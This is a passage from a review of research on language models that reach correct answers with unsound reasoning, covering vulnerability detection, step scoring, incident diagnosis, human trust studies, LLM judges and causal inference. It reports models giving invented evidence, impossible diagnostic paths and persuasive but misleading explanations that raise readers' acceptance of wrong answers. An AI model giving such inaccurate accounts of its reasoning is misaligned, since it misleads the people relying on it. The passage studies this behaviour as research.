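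Luck is a bigger concern. Only 52.5 per cent of all the verdicts were correct, and guessing would have got about 50 per cent right, since half of the samples were vulnerable. But a model can score near chance without guessing. If it names the right cause in the original code and then fails to notice the repair, it gets one verdict right and one wrong. Whether or not the models were guessing, each reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30 per cent of the pairs.

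Lu and colleagues then tested whether models still reason correctly when code is changed without altering its meaning. They took 100 short test programs, removed comments and names that gave the fault away, and applied changes such as renaming variables and inserting lines that never run. They left the faulty lines as they were. They scored the models with a reasoning F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified and counts only the faults that a model explains correctly. When the models were given only the code, the average score fell from 53.5 to 26.8 per cent. It fell by 14.5 percentage points when they were also told the type of fault.

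Larger model size did little to prevent scores from falling. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.1 to 22.9 per cent on code alone, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that is small compared with the leading ones, fell only from 89.1 to 72.1 per cent.

Most of the wrong explanations came from misreading the code or from faulty logic, such as ignoring a safety check that disproved the claim. Invented variables and functions were less common. A tool that only checks whether the variables and functions an explanation names exist would therefore miss most of these errors.

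The ten models date from 2025 or earlier and worked only with the code they were given. In a small follow-up on other code, Claude Code and Codex, which search the surrounding software themselves, scored 78.5 and 81.4 per cent on reasoning F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own scored about 70 per cent on the same samples, so searching can explain only part of the improvement over the first test. Lu and colleagues also trained an 8B model to link each step of its explanation to earlier ones, which improved its reasoning.

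### Scoring every step

A judge that looks only at the final cause ignores mistakes along the way. Advani instead scored every step in 10,734 worked answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A correct step gets 1 point, a partly flawed one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The Reasoning Integrity Score (RIS) is the average over the $n$ steps:

$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of step $i$. Advani counts the reasoning as flawed if its RIS is below 0.8. By this standard, between 50 and 69 per cent of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. The range is wider when the tasks are separated:

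| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Questions combining several facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, a four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and fails, but a five-step solution with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A ten-step solution can pass with two wrong steps, even if everything else in the solution depends on one of them.

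To see how much this can matter, suppose that every step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The share of solutions that count as flawed would then be:

| Length of solution | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 10 steps | 1% | 7% | 26% |

The model is equally error-prone in every cell of this table, yet the result ranges from 1 to 34 per cent. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and raising false alarms, but gives no results for the other cut-offs. The real figures may be less sensitive to the cut-off than the invented ones, but readers can't tell without those results.

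The table also casts doubt on one of Advani's suggestions, that Qwen did worst because its longer solutions have more opportunities for error. The score is an average, so extra steps can just as easily reduce an error's effect on it.

Advani reports an agreement of κ = 0.657 on a sample of 500 steps. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.657 means that they agree about 83 per cent of the time. The raters appear to have been three language models rather than people. If so, the models were fairly consistent with each other but could still have made the same mistakes.

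The paper is also inconsistent about how the scoring worked. According to the main text, the three models scored each step as 0, 0.5 or 1. The supplement names two different models and gives a yes-or-no question, which asks whether the supplied context fully supports the step. With that question, a true step that comes from the model's own knowledge could fail. (Advani also found that supplying reference material raised the scores, while asking the models to criticise their own work often lowered them.)

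Averaging over steps would work even less well for reasoning models, which often try an approach and abandon it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each later step relied on, and found that 79.6 per cent of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of thought. Another 6 per cent were connected to an answer that was still correct, and the remaining 14.4 per cent led to a wrong answer. A score that averages every step would penalise a model for wrong steps it had abandoned, even though they don't make its final argument flawed.

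### A correct diagnosis by an impossible route

Cloud services consist of many programs that call one another, so a fault in one can set off alerts in several others. Engineers have to trace the alerts back to the source. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models with 3B to 104B parameters on this task. For each fault, a model had to propose three diagnoses, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path along which it spread. Some runs gave the model all the information at once. In others, the model used software tools to look up parts of the system, either as it went along or after writing a plan.

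The researchers don't report how many correct diagnoses in their 48,000 runs had bad reasons, but their accuracy figures let us work out how many, at least, had one kind of bad reason, a path that doesn't exist. On the easier of the two systems, using tools as it went along, Qwen 3 4B got the component and the type right in 27 per cent of its first-choice diagnoses. Only 1 per cent of its first choices gave a path that was possible in that system. Even if all of those paths came with correct diagnoses, more than nine in ten of the correct diagnoses must have come with an impossible path.

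By the same calculation, at least six in ten of Qwen 3 32B's correct diagnoses came with an impossible path, since 29 per cent of its diagnoses were correct but only 11 per cent of its paths were possible. For Llama 3.3 70B, 27 per cent of diagnoses were correct and 62 per cent of paths were possible. Every correct diagnosis could therefore have had a possible path, so the calculation can't give a minimum above zero.

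The difference between the two Qwen models seems to come from how they used the tools. The 4B model consulted the map of the system in only 23.4 per cent of these runs, so it mostly had to guess how the components were connected. When both models received the whole map at the start, the lower limit was about half for each. Some of these paths may be nearly right, since a path that skips a single connection also counts as impossible.

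Riddell and colleagues also sorted the models' reasoning errors into 16 types. GPT-5 looked for them in 3,073 of the runs, and two of the researchers checked 30 of its assessments, with a kappa of 0.92. For each type, they compared the chance of a correct diagnosis with and without the error:

$$\text{RD} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no error}), \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no error})}$$

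If 40 per cent of diagnoses are correct without the error and 20 per cent with it, the risk difference (RD) is −0.20 and the relative risk (RR) is 0.5. Four types of error predicted a wrong diagnosis most clearly:

- settling on one explanation early and neglecting the others
- repeating the same reasoning without getting any further
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

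Each error was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45 per cent less likely when the error was present. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the wrong diagnoses, because a difficult fault could make a model both reason in circles and get the answer wrong.

The most common errors were of other kinds, including invented evidence, evidence too weak for the conclusion, events in the wrong order and causal links that neither the alerts nor the map supported. None of these was among the clearest predictors of a wrong diagnosis, and runs with weak evidence were correct more often than runs without it. Riddell and colleagues attribute that last result to their scoring. A run counted as correct if any of its three diagnoses was right, and as containing an error if any of the three had one. A model could get the first diagnosis right and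 then invent weak grounds for the other two that the task required. The scoring therefore can't show how often the weak evidence belonged to the correct diagnosis.

### Checks by hand and by calculation

GPT-5 was the judge in both software studies, so measurements that don't depend on a language model would be useful. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), people read the explanations. Three models with 14B, 24B and 32B parameters sorted intensive-care records by the kind of breathing support each patient had received. All three made reasoning errors, including on records they classified correctly.

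A common mistake was to treat any mention of a ventilator as proof that the patient had a tube in the windpipe, although ventilators can also work through a mask. If the patient did have a tube, the classification was still correct. In another case, the 32B model cited several records of high-flow oxygen, later treated them as insufficient without explaining the change, and still gave the correct category.

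The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, even though they had helped define the error types. Pungitore and colleagues therefore recorded only whether a response contained an error, not how many. Their results show that errors occur in models of this size, but are too uncertain to give a precise rate. The results also don't follow model size, since the 24B model had the fewest logical errors.

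Judging whether a whole argument is logical may be harder than judging whether it names the right cause. Human annotators in Lu and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.85 on a task that included checking stated causes against known ones.

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used problems small enough for a computer to solve exactly, so checking the answers required no judgement. Examples include crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole, and ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A program called a model checker goes through every possible situation and calculates the best chance of success from each one. Gross and Spieker asked language models questions such as which move was best or worst and whether success was still possible, then compared the answers with the exact results.

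The questions test individual facts because explanations depend on them. For example, "The robot went left because going right leads to a dead end" is unsound if going right doesn't lead to a dead end. The test covers only these individual claims, so a model could pass it and still combine true claims into a bad argument.

Averaged over seven problems, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. Random answers scored 0.51. The 1B model scored lower than random answers only on questions that Gross and Spieker had picked because they were difficult. On randomly chosen questions, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.54 for random answers.

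The 1B model scored exactly 0.50 on the difficult questions about dead ends in all seven problems. Half of these questions had the answer yes and half had the answer no, so the model may have given the same answer every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also differ in generation and training, and Qwen3.5 reasons step by step before it answers.

### A false premise in an intact argument

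An explanation can be wrong without a mistake in its reasoning. In *From Small to Large*, the two medical answers that differ over one anatomical fact came from a smaller and a larger Qwen model, and both reach conclusions that follow from their earlier steps. The study describes a false premise in otherwise orderly reasoning as the typical form of a wrong answer among its models, but doesn't count how often this occurs.

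This is a different problem from a correct answer with wrong reasons. The faulty model lacked a fact, and training it to reason more carefully from its premises would not have supplied it. A misleading detail in the question can instead damage the reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added such details to economics exam questions for 38 models and found that the reasoning got worse while the answers kept their form. A reader who sees only a well-organised wrong answer can't tell whether the model lacked a fact or was misled into reasoning badly.

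The medical study also compared how accurately a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers answered 3,076 exam questions. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. Their advantage was 10.8 points on questions that mostly test single facts, but only 1.3 points on questions about the abstract of a medical study. This fits the idea that smaller models mainly lack knowledge, because an abstract supplies much of the information needed to answer. However, even the best models scored only about 80 per cent on the abstract questions, so larger models may have had little room to do better.

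Answer options give a model another way to be right without knowing why, because it can recognise the answer or rule out the alternatives. When the researchers removed the options from the 2,576 questions where this was possible, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The drop shows how often a model can pick an answer that it could not have produced without the options. It doesn't measure how many answers had bad reasons, since ruling out alternatives may be good reasoning.

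The options also made smaller models look closer to larger ones. On these questions, the gap was 10.1 percentage points with the options and 13.4 without them. The widening depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points, because the larger models already scored near the maximum with the options and had little room to pull ahead. It disappears when the comparison uses odds.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

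These results can't be combined into one statement, such as "about half of correct answers have wrong reasons", because the percentages count different things. *GRACE* (2026), for example, found that 49.5 per cent of chains of thought with at least one unfaithful step, here meaning a step that departs from the supplied text, still ended in the correct answer. Advani's figure for Mistral 7B, 50.2 per cent, is close to this but measures the share of correct answers that had wrong reasons.

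Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its reasoning is flawed in 200 cases, and 100 of those end in a correct answer. Half of the flawed cases end in correct answers, as in GRACE, but only 12.5 per cent of the correct answers (100 of 800) have flawed reasoning, which is the kind of share Advani reports.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Wrong cause of the fault | Correct verdicts | 30.3% |
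| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | Correct answers | 50–69% |
| *GRACE* | Correct final answer | Chains with an unfaithful step | 49.5% |
| *ReasoningFlow* | No connection to the final answer | Wrong steps | 79.6% |

Even the two studies that start from correct answers use different criteria for a wrong explanation. Lu and colleagues would accept an explanation with several bad steps if it named the right cause. Advani would reject it if the bad steps brought the average below 0.8, but would accept a long explanation that got only the cause wrong.

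The share also depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose a model can reliably answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get 85 per cent right, and about 6 per cent of its correct answers will be lucky. A weaker model that can reliably answer 40 per cent will get 55 per cent right, but 27 per cent of its correct answers will be lucky. With only two options, the lucky shares rise to 11 and 43 per cent. If the models have to write their own answers, both shares fall almost to zero. A smaller model can therefore give wrong reasons for a larger share of its correct answers just because it can reliably answer fewer questions, and the size of the difference will depend on the test format.

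## Why readers and automatic graders miss the errors

Flawed reasoning does more harm when readers don't notice it, and readers who can't check an answer have only the explanation to go by. If the shop owner would find a paragraph crediting the lights just as convincing as one crediting Christmas, the owner can't judge which is right by how convincing they are.

Bayes' rule shows how much a convincing explanation should change the odds that an answer is right:

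$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a model writes convincing explanations for 80 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. If it writes them for only 40 per cent of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation doubles those odds.

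### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation is persuasive if it makes readers accept an answer more often. It is informative if it raises their acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones. The figures below are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements, model right 50% of the time | Correct judgements, model right 90% of the time |
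|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 | 55% | 59% |
| Persuasive only | 75% | 65% | 10 | 55% | 71% |
| Informative | 70% | 40% | 30 | 65% | 69% |

The last column shows how an average can mislead. When the model is nearly always right, readers make more correct judgements by agreeing with it more often. The merely persuasive explanation therefore produces the most correct judgements, even though it leads readers to accept 65 per cent of the wrong answers. A study has to report results for right and wrong answers separately to show whether its explanations helped readers tell the two apart.

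### Readers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did report them separately. They showed 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

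The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, or arguments by DeepSeek-V3, a model that had not produced the answers. For the one-sided arguments, the researchers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Explanations rated helpful |
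|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better because it raised acceptance of both, but the increase was still larger for right answers.

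None of these improvements is certain, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on a change in the gap is 19 points either way, larger than any of the changes. The clearest contrast is between the two kinds of argument. After adjusting for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with arguments for and against. Readers accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown.

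Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found a full chain of thought helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were less accurate when they found it helpful (55.8 per cent correct, against 66.7 per cent). *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of responses of different quality and likewise found that their trust did not always match the quality.

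*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that comes closer to testing persuasion alone. Its 320 participants judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each task, all four groups saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none, and in an exploratory analysis their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, seemed to produce less agreement than the neutral ones.

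### Reasons without content

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, as in "The lights raised sales because they led customers to buy more". If people find such an explanation as convincing as a real one, something other than its content must be convincing them.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested something close to this with two language models in place of human readers. The models saw forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and estimated how far off each one was. Some forecasts came with an explanation written for that week, and others with one written for a different week. The second kind had content but was irrelevant, and a careful reader could have noticed that it didn't match the figures.

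| | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation for that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence rose with the real explanations and probably with the swapped ones (p = 0.051). The difference in confidence between real and swapped explanations could easily be due to chance.

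In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the figures that went into the forecasts and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges caught 30 per cent of the bad forecasts when they saw no explanation and 15 per cent when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting program had used the corrupted figures, which made a bad forecast look reasonable.

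Evidence from people is more mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies in which placebic explanations increased agreement with an AI system or caused misplaced trust. It also reviews one in which they increased trust only when people believed a human had written them. In an earlier study by the same authors, content did matter when people had to use it. People learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

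### When explanations do help

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had the most favourable result. It found that explanations improved people's accuracy by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by 24.73 per cent. Twenty volunteers looked at networks of people who had rated how much they trusted one another, and worked out how much one member would trust another. They answered each of 12 questions twice, once with a model's reasoning and once without.

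These volunteers could check what they read, because the network was in front of them. The researchers had also hidden the model's final answer, so the volunteers had no answer to accept or reject. The explanation worked more like a lesson in a method they had never learned. Answering each question twice may also have helped, depending on which version came first.

Persuasion could still account for part of the gain. The three models that wrote the explanations answered about two thirds of the questions correctly on the source dataset, so anyone who simply followed their reasoning would often have reached the right answer. Wang and colleagues report only averages over good and bad explanations together.

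*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task, with the model's accuracy held at 60 per cent. On one of them, logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw only the model's answer agreed with 62.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 27.5 per cent of its wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation agreed with 89.2 per cent of the right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. The explanations helped, but readers still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

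On visual puzzles, explanations brought no such benefit. People who saw them corrected only 16.2 per cent of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group that had help from a model, though the differences between groups may be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Then seeing its explanation increased confidence but not accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent.

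Model accuracy was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain this contrast. A likelier reason is that readers can check an argument about a written passage against the passage line by line, which is harder to do with a verbal description of shapes. But ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, so the logic explanations may have been better.

Two other results suggest that checking helps. Sun describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues (2026) in which people could open the evidence behind each claim, and 64 per cent of them opened both passages every time. Explanations did not make them rely too much on the model, and they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw no explanation judged correctly 80.0 per cent of the time on problems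 they said they could answer immediately, but 46.7 per cent of the time on problems they said they couldn't solve.

### Language models as graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade explanations instead. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether reading a chain of thought makes a model judge more accurate. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2 per cent right. Ten models then marked each answer right or wrong, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The table shows the results for four of them, recalculated as shares of the right and wrong answers.

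| Judge | Right answers accepted, without → with chain | Wrong answers accepted, without → with chain | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 35 → 10 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 62 → 48 |

Qwen3-8B, the small judge, accepted nearly every answer after reading the chain of thought. It was grading its own answers, but Llama 3 8B and 70B also accepted more wrong answers after reading the chains. Claude instead rejected more answers, both right and wrong. This raised its accuracy from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. Of these four judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

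Tu and colleagues separated style from truth by inserting true but irrelevant facts into coherent chains. Nearly all the judges then rejected more answers. False facts in the same places increased rejections further. Judges therefore respond both to how well a chain reads and to whether it is true. Earlier studies found that judges are also sensitive to length, but these longer chains were accepted less often, so length alone doesn't make judges accept an answer.

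Missing steps are especially hard for judges to notice. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, replaced one step in each with an illogical one, and gave the whole solution to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini. The judges reported an error in 88 to 94 per cent of the altered solutions, but also in 40 to 55 per cent of the originals. They identified the altered step only 56 to 68 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead deleted 70 per cent of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still rated their completeness at around 3 out of 4.

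*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a missed error. A model inferred that something was controlled from the facts that it was operational and had dispensers. This step needs a rule linking the three properties, which the problem supplied but the solution never cited. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, probably because they filled in the rule themselves.

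In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write a correct answer with deliberately flawed reasoning, then asked each model whether its own reasoning was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the models had deliberately left their reasoning incomplete, the average was −0.08, close to chance.

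The low score doesn't prove that GPT-5 overlooks bad reasoning, because a model also loses the point if it writes valid reasoning when it was supposed to write flawed reasoning and then correctly calls it valid. The test measures whether a model is consistent with itself rather than whether it can catch someone else's mistake. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* provides stronger evidence against GPT-5 as a judge, since GPT-5 gave full marks to nearly half of the badly reasoned solutions there.

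### What readability and accuracy scores leave out

Readability formulas can't detect a false premise, because they only measure the form of the text. The Flesch reading ease score, for example, is

$$206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The sentence "Sales rose just as much in the last two Decembers" supports the conclusion that Christmas explains the increase. Changing "rose" to "fell" removes that support but doesn't change the readability score, because both words have one syllable.

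Broader quality ratings can also fail to reveal the problem. The two models that wrote Lukassen and colleagues' explanations had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 in earlier ratings of qualities such as plausibility and coherence, but their explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in any of the five experiments.

Answer accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, so it misses unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models answered 80.1 per cent of 146 competition mathematics problems correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6 per cent of those correct answers. The models therefore solved about 40 per cent of the problems soundly.

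Using both scores together doesn't solve the problem. The explanation "Lighting never affects what customers buy, so the rise must come from Christmas" is easy to read and reaches the right verdict, so it would do well on both. To find the fault, a grader has to check whether the claim about lighting is true.

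## Causal claims without sufficient support

Checking each statement in an explanation would expose a false claim, such as that lighting never affects what customers buy, but it would miss a faulty causal link between true statements. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026), a set of test questions from Indian school textbooks and exams, includes the true statements that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture and that the medulla oblongata regulates coughing, sneezing and vomiting. The second doesn't explain the first, so a model that joined them with "because" would give a bad explanation even though both statements would pass a fact-check.

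A stricter fact-checker could also check the joined sentence, which is false, but would need evidence about the causal link as well as the two statements. A causal claim can be true and still lack support, as with the shop's lights.

Unsupported causal claims are therefore a separate error by definition. The distinction would matter less if the two errors always rose and fell together, because a model that learned more facts would then also invent fewer causal links. Experiments can show whether the rate of one error changes without the other.

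### Causes in chance patterns

Suppose that 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while another 100 don't take it and 40 of them recover too. Psychologists call the difference between the two recovery rates the contingency:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{pill}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no pill}) = \frac{40}{100} - \frac{40}{100} = 0$$

These figures give no reason to think that the pill works, but people who see such cases one after another often conclude that it does. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality.

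In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1,000 scenarios with zero contingency, meaning that the outcome was equally likely with or without the treatment. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 cases, and the models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The researchers counted only 0 as correct. GPT-4o mini never gave that answer, and its median rating was 75.7. Claude answered 0 in 4.6 per cent of scenarios and had a median of 50, while Gemini answered 0 in 20.5 per cent and had a median of 45.

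Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model could reasonably rate as effective whatever the list shows. But the ratings were no lower for invented treatments of invented diseases, so knowledge of real medicine can't explain the result. A bigger weakness is that the treatment had no effect in any scenario. A model that avoids the ends of a rating scale would also appear to infer causes where there were none, as the researchers acknowledge. Only scenarios with effective treatments could have shown whether the models rated those any higher.

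In an earlier experiment, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) had the same three models write news headlines for 100 research abstracts about chance correlations, such as one between an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as causal in 35 per cent of its headlines and Gemini in 34 per cent. Claude did so least often, at a rate close to the 22 per cent an earlier study found in human-written press releases. All three models did so more often when the prompt implied that the user already believed in a causal link.

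The comparison with people is loose, because the press releases described real research, while a headline about a meme and wind power may be a joke. Still, a fact-checker who compared the figures behind these headlines with the abstracts would have found the figures correct.

### True figures and wrong conclusions

Even a large, accurate dataset can suggest the wrong cause. The invented figures below show Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset reverses within each of its parts.

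| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Older patients | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Over all patients, recovery is 20 percentage points higher with the drug, but within each age group it is 10 points lower. The drug looks effective overall because most people who took it were young, and young people recover more often anyway. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A model that concludes "the drug helps" from the bottom row has quoted two correct percentages that don't support its conclusion.

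Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on 15 kinds of problem like this one. (The title refers to hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and drownings.) Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets with known causes. GPT-4o marked the answers using a scoring guide, and its marks differed from human statisticians' by an average of 11 per cent of the available marks.

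The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.7 per cent of the marks when it read the raw data and 43.0 per cent when it could write and run code to analyse them. Size made little difference in Llama 3.1, the one family with two sizes, which scored 17.9 per cent at 8B and 19.8 per cent at 70B when reading the raw data.

Each question came in five versions. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest just asked whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across all problems, o4-mini's score with raw data fell from 60.7 per cent on the easiest versions to 17.8 per cent on the hardest. It could often deal with a pitfall when the question pointed it out, but it seldom looked for one unprompted. A low score doesn't always mean a false causal claim, because an answer could also lose marks for leaving out part of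 the analysis.

Two smaller demonstrations show unsupported claims more directly. In one, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's health effects, varying both the drink's name and whether the data showed benefit or harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four combinations of name and data. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

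The other demonstration used real data on the success rates of men and women who applied for research funding in the Netherlands. Every model tested either blamed gender bias for the differences or explained them by Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis found no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline, and found that women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive ones. This doesn't prove that the funding process was fair, but the models claimed more than the data could support.

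### True but irrelevant reasons

These experiments don't compare missing links with false statements, but CLEAR-3K does. It has 3,008 pairs, each made up of an assertion and a proposed reason:

| Type of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Both statements true, and the reason explains the assertion | 1,177 |
| Both statements true, but the reason doesn't explain the assertion | 718 |
| Reason false | 616 |
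| Assertion false | 497 |

Liu and colleagues asked 21 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, whether the reason causally explains the assertion. The correct answer is yes only for the first type.

When both statements were true, Qwen3 14B gave these answers:

| | Answered yes | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explains the assertion | 938 | 237 |
| Reason doesn't explain it | 169 | 546 |

It was right 78.5 per cent of the time. That sounds good, but a model that always answered yes would have been right 62 per cent of the time without telling the two kinds of pair apart. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses, whatever the mix of pairs:

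$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TP+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct yes answers, $TN$ correct no answers, $FP$ wrong yes answers and $FN$ wrong no answers. For Qwen3 14B,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{938 \times 546 - 169 \times 237}{\sqrt{1175 \times 715 \times 1107 \times 783}} = \frac{472{,}095}{853{,}349} \approx 0.55$$

No model scored above 0.55 on these pairs. The next table shows nine of the 21.

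| Model | Yes when the reason explains | No when it is true but irrelevant | No when either statement is false | MCC, both statements true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 87% | 93% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 68% | 77% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 64% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39% | 83% | 82% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 71% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 66% | 87% | 0.55 |
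| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 76% | 94% | 0.55 |
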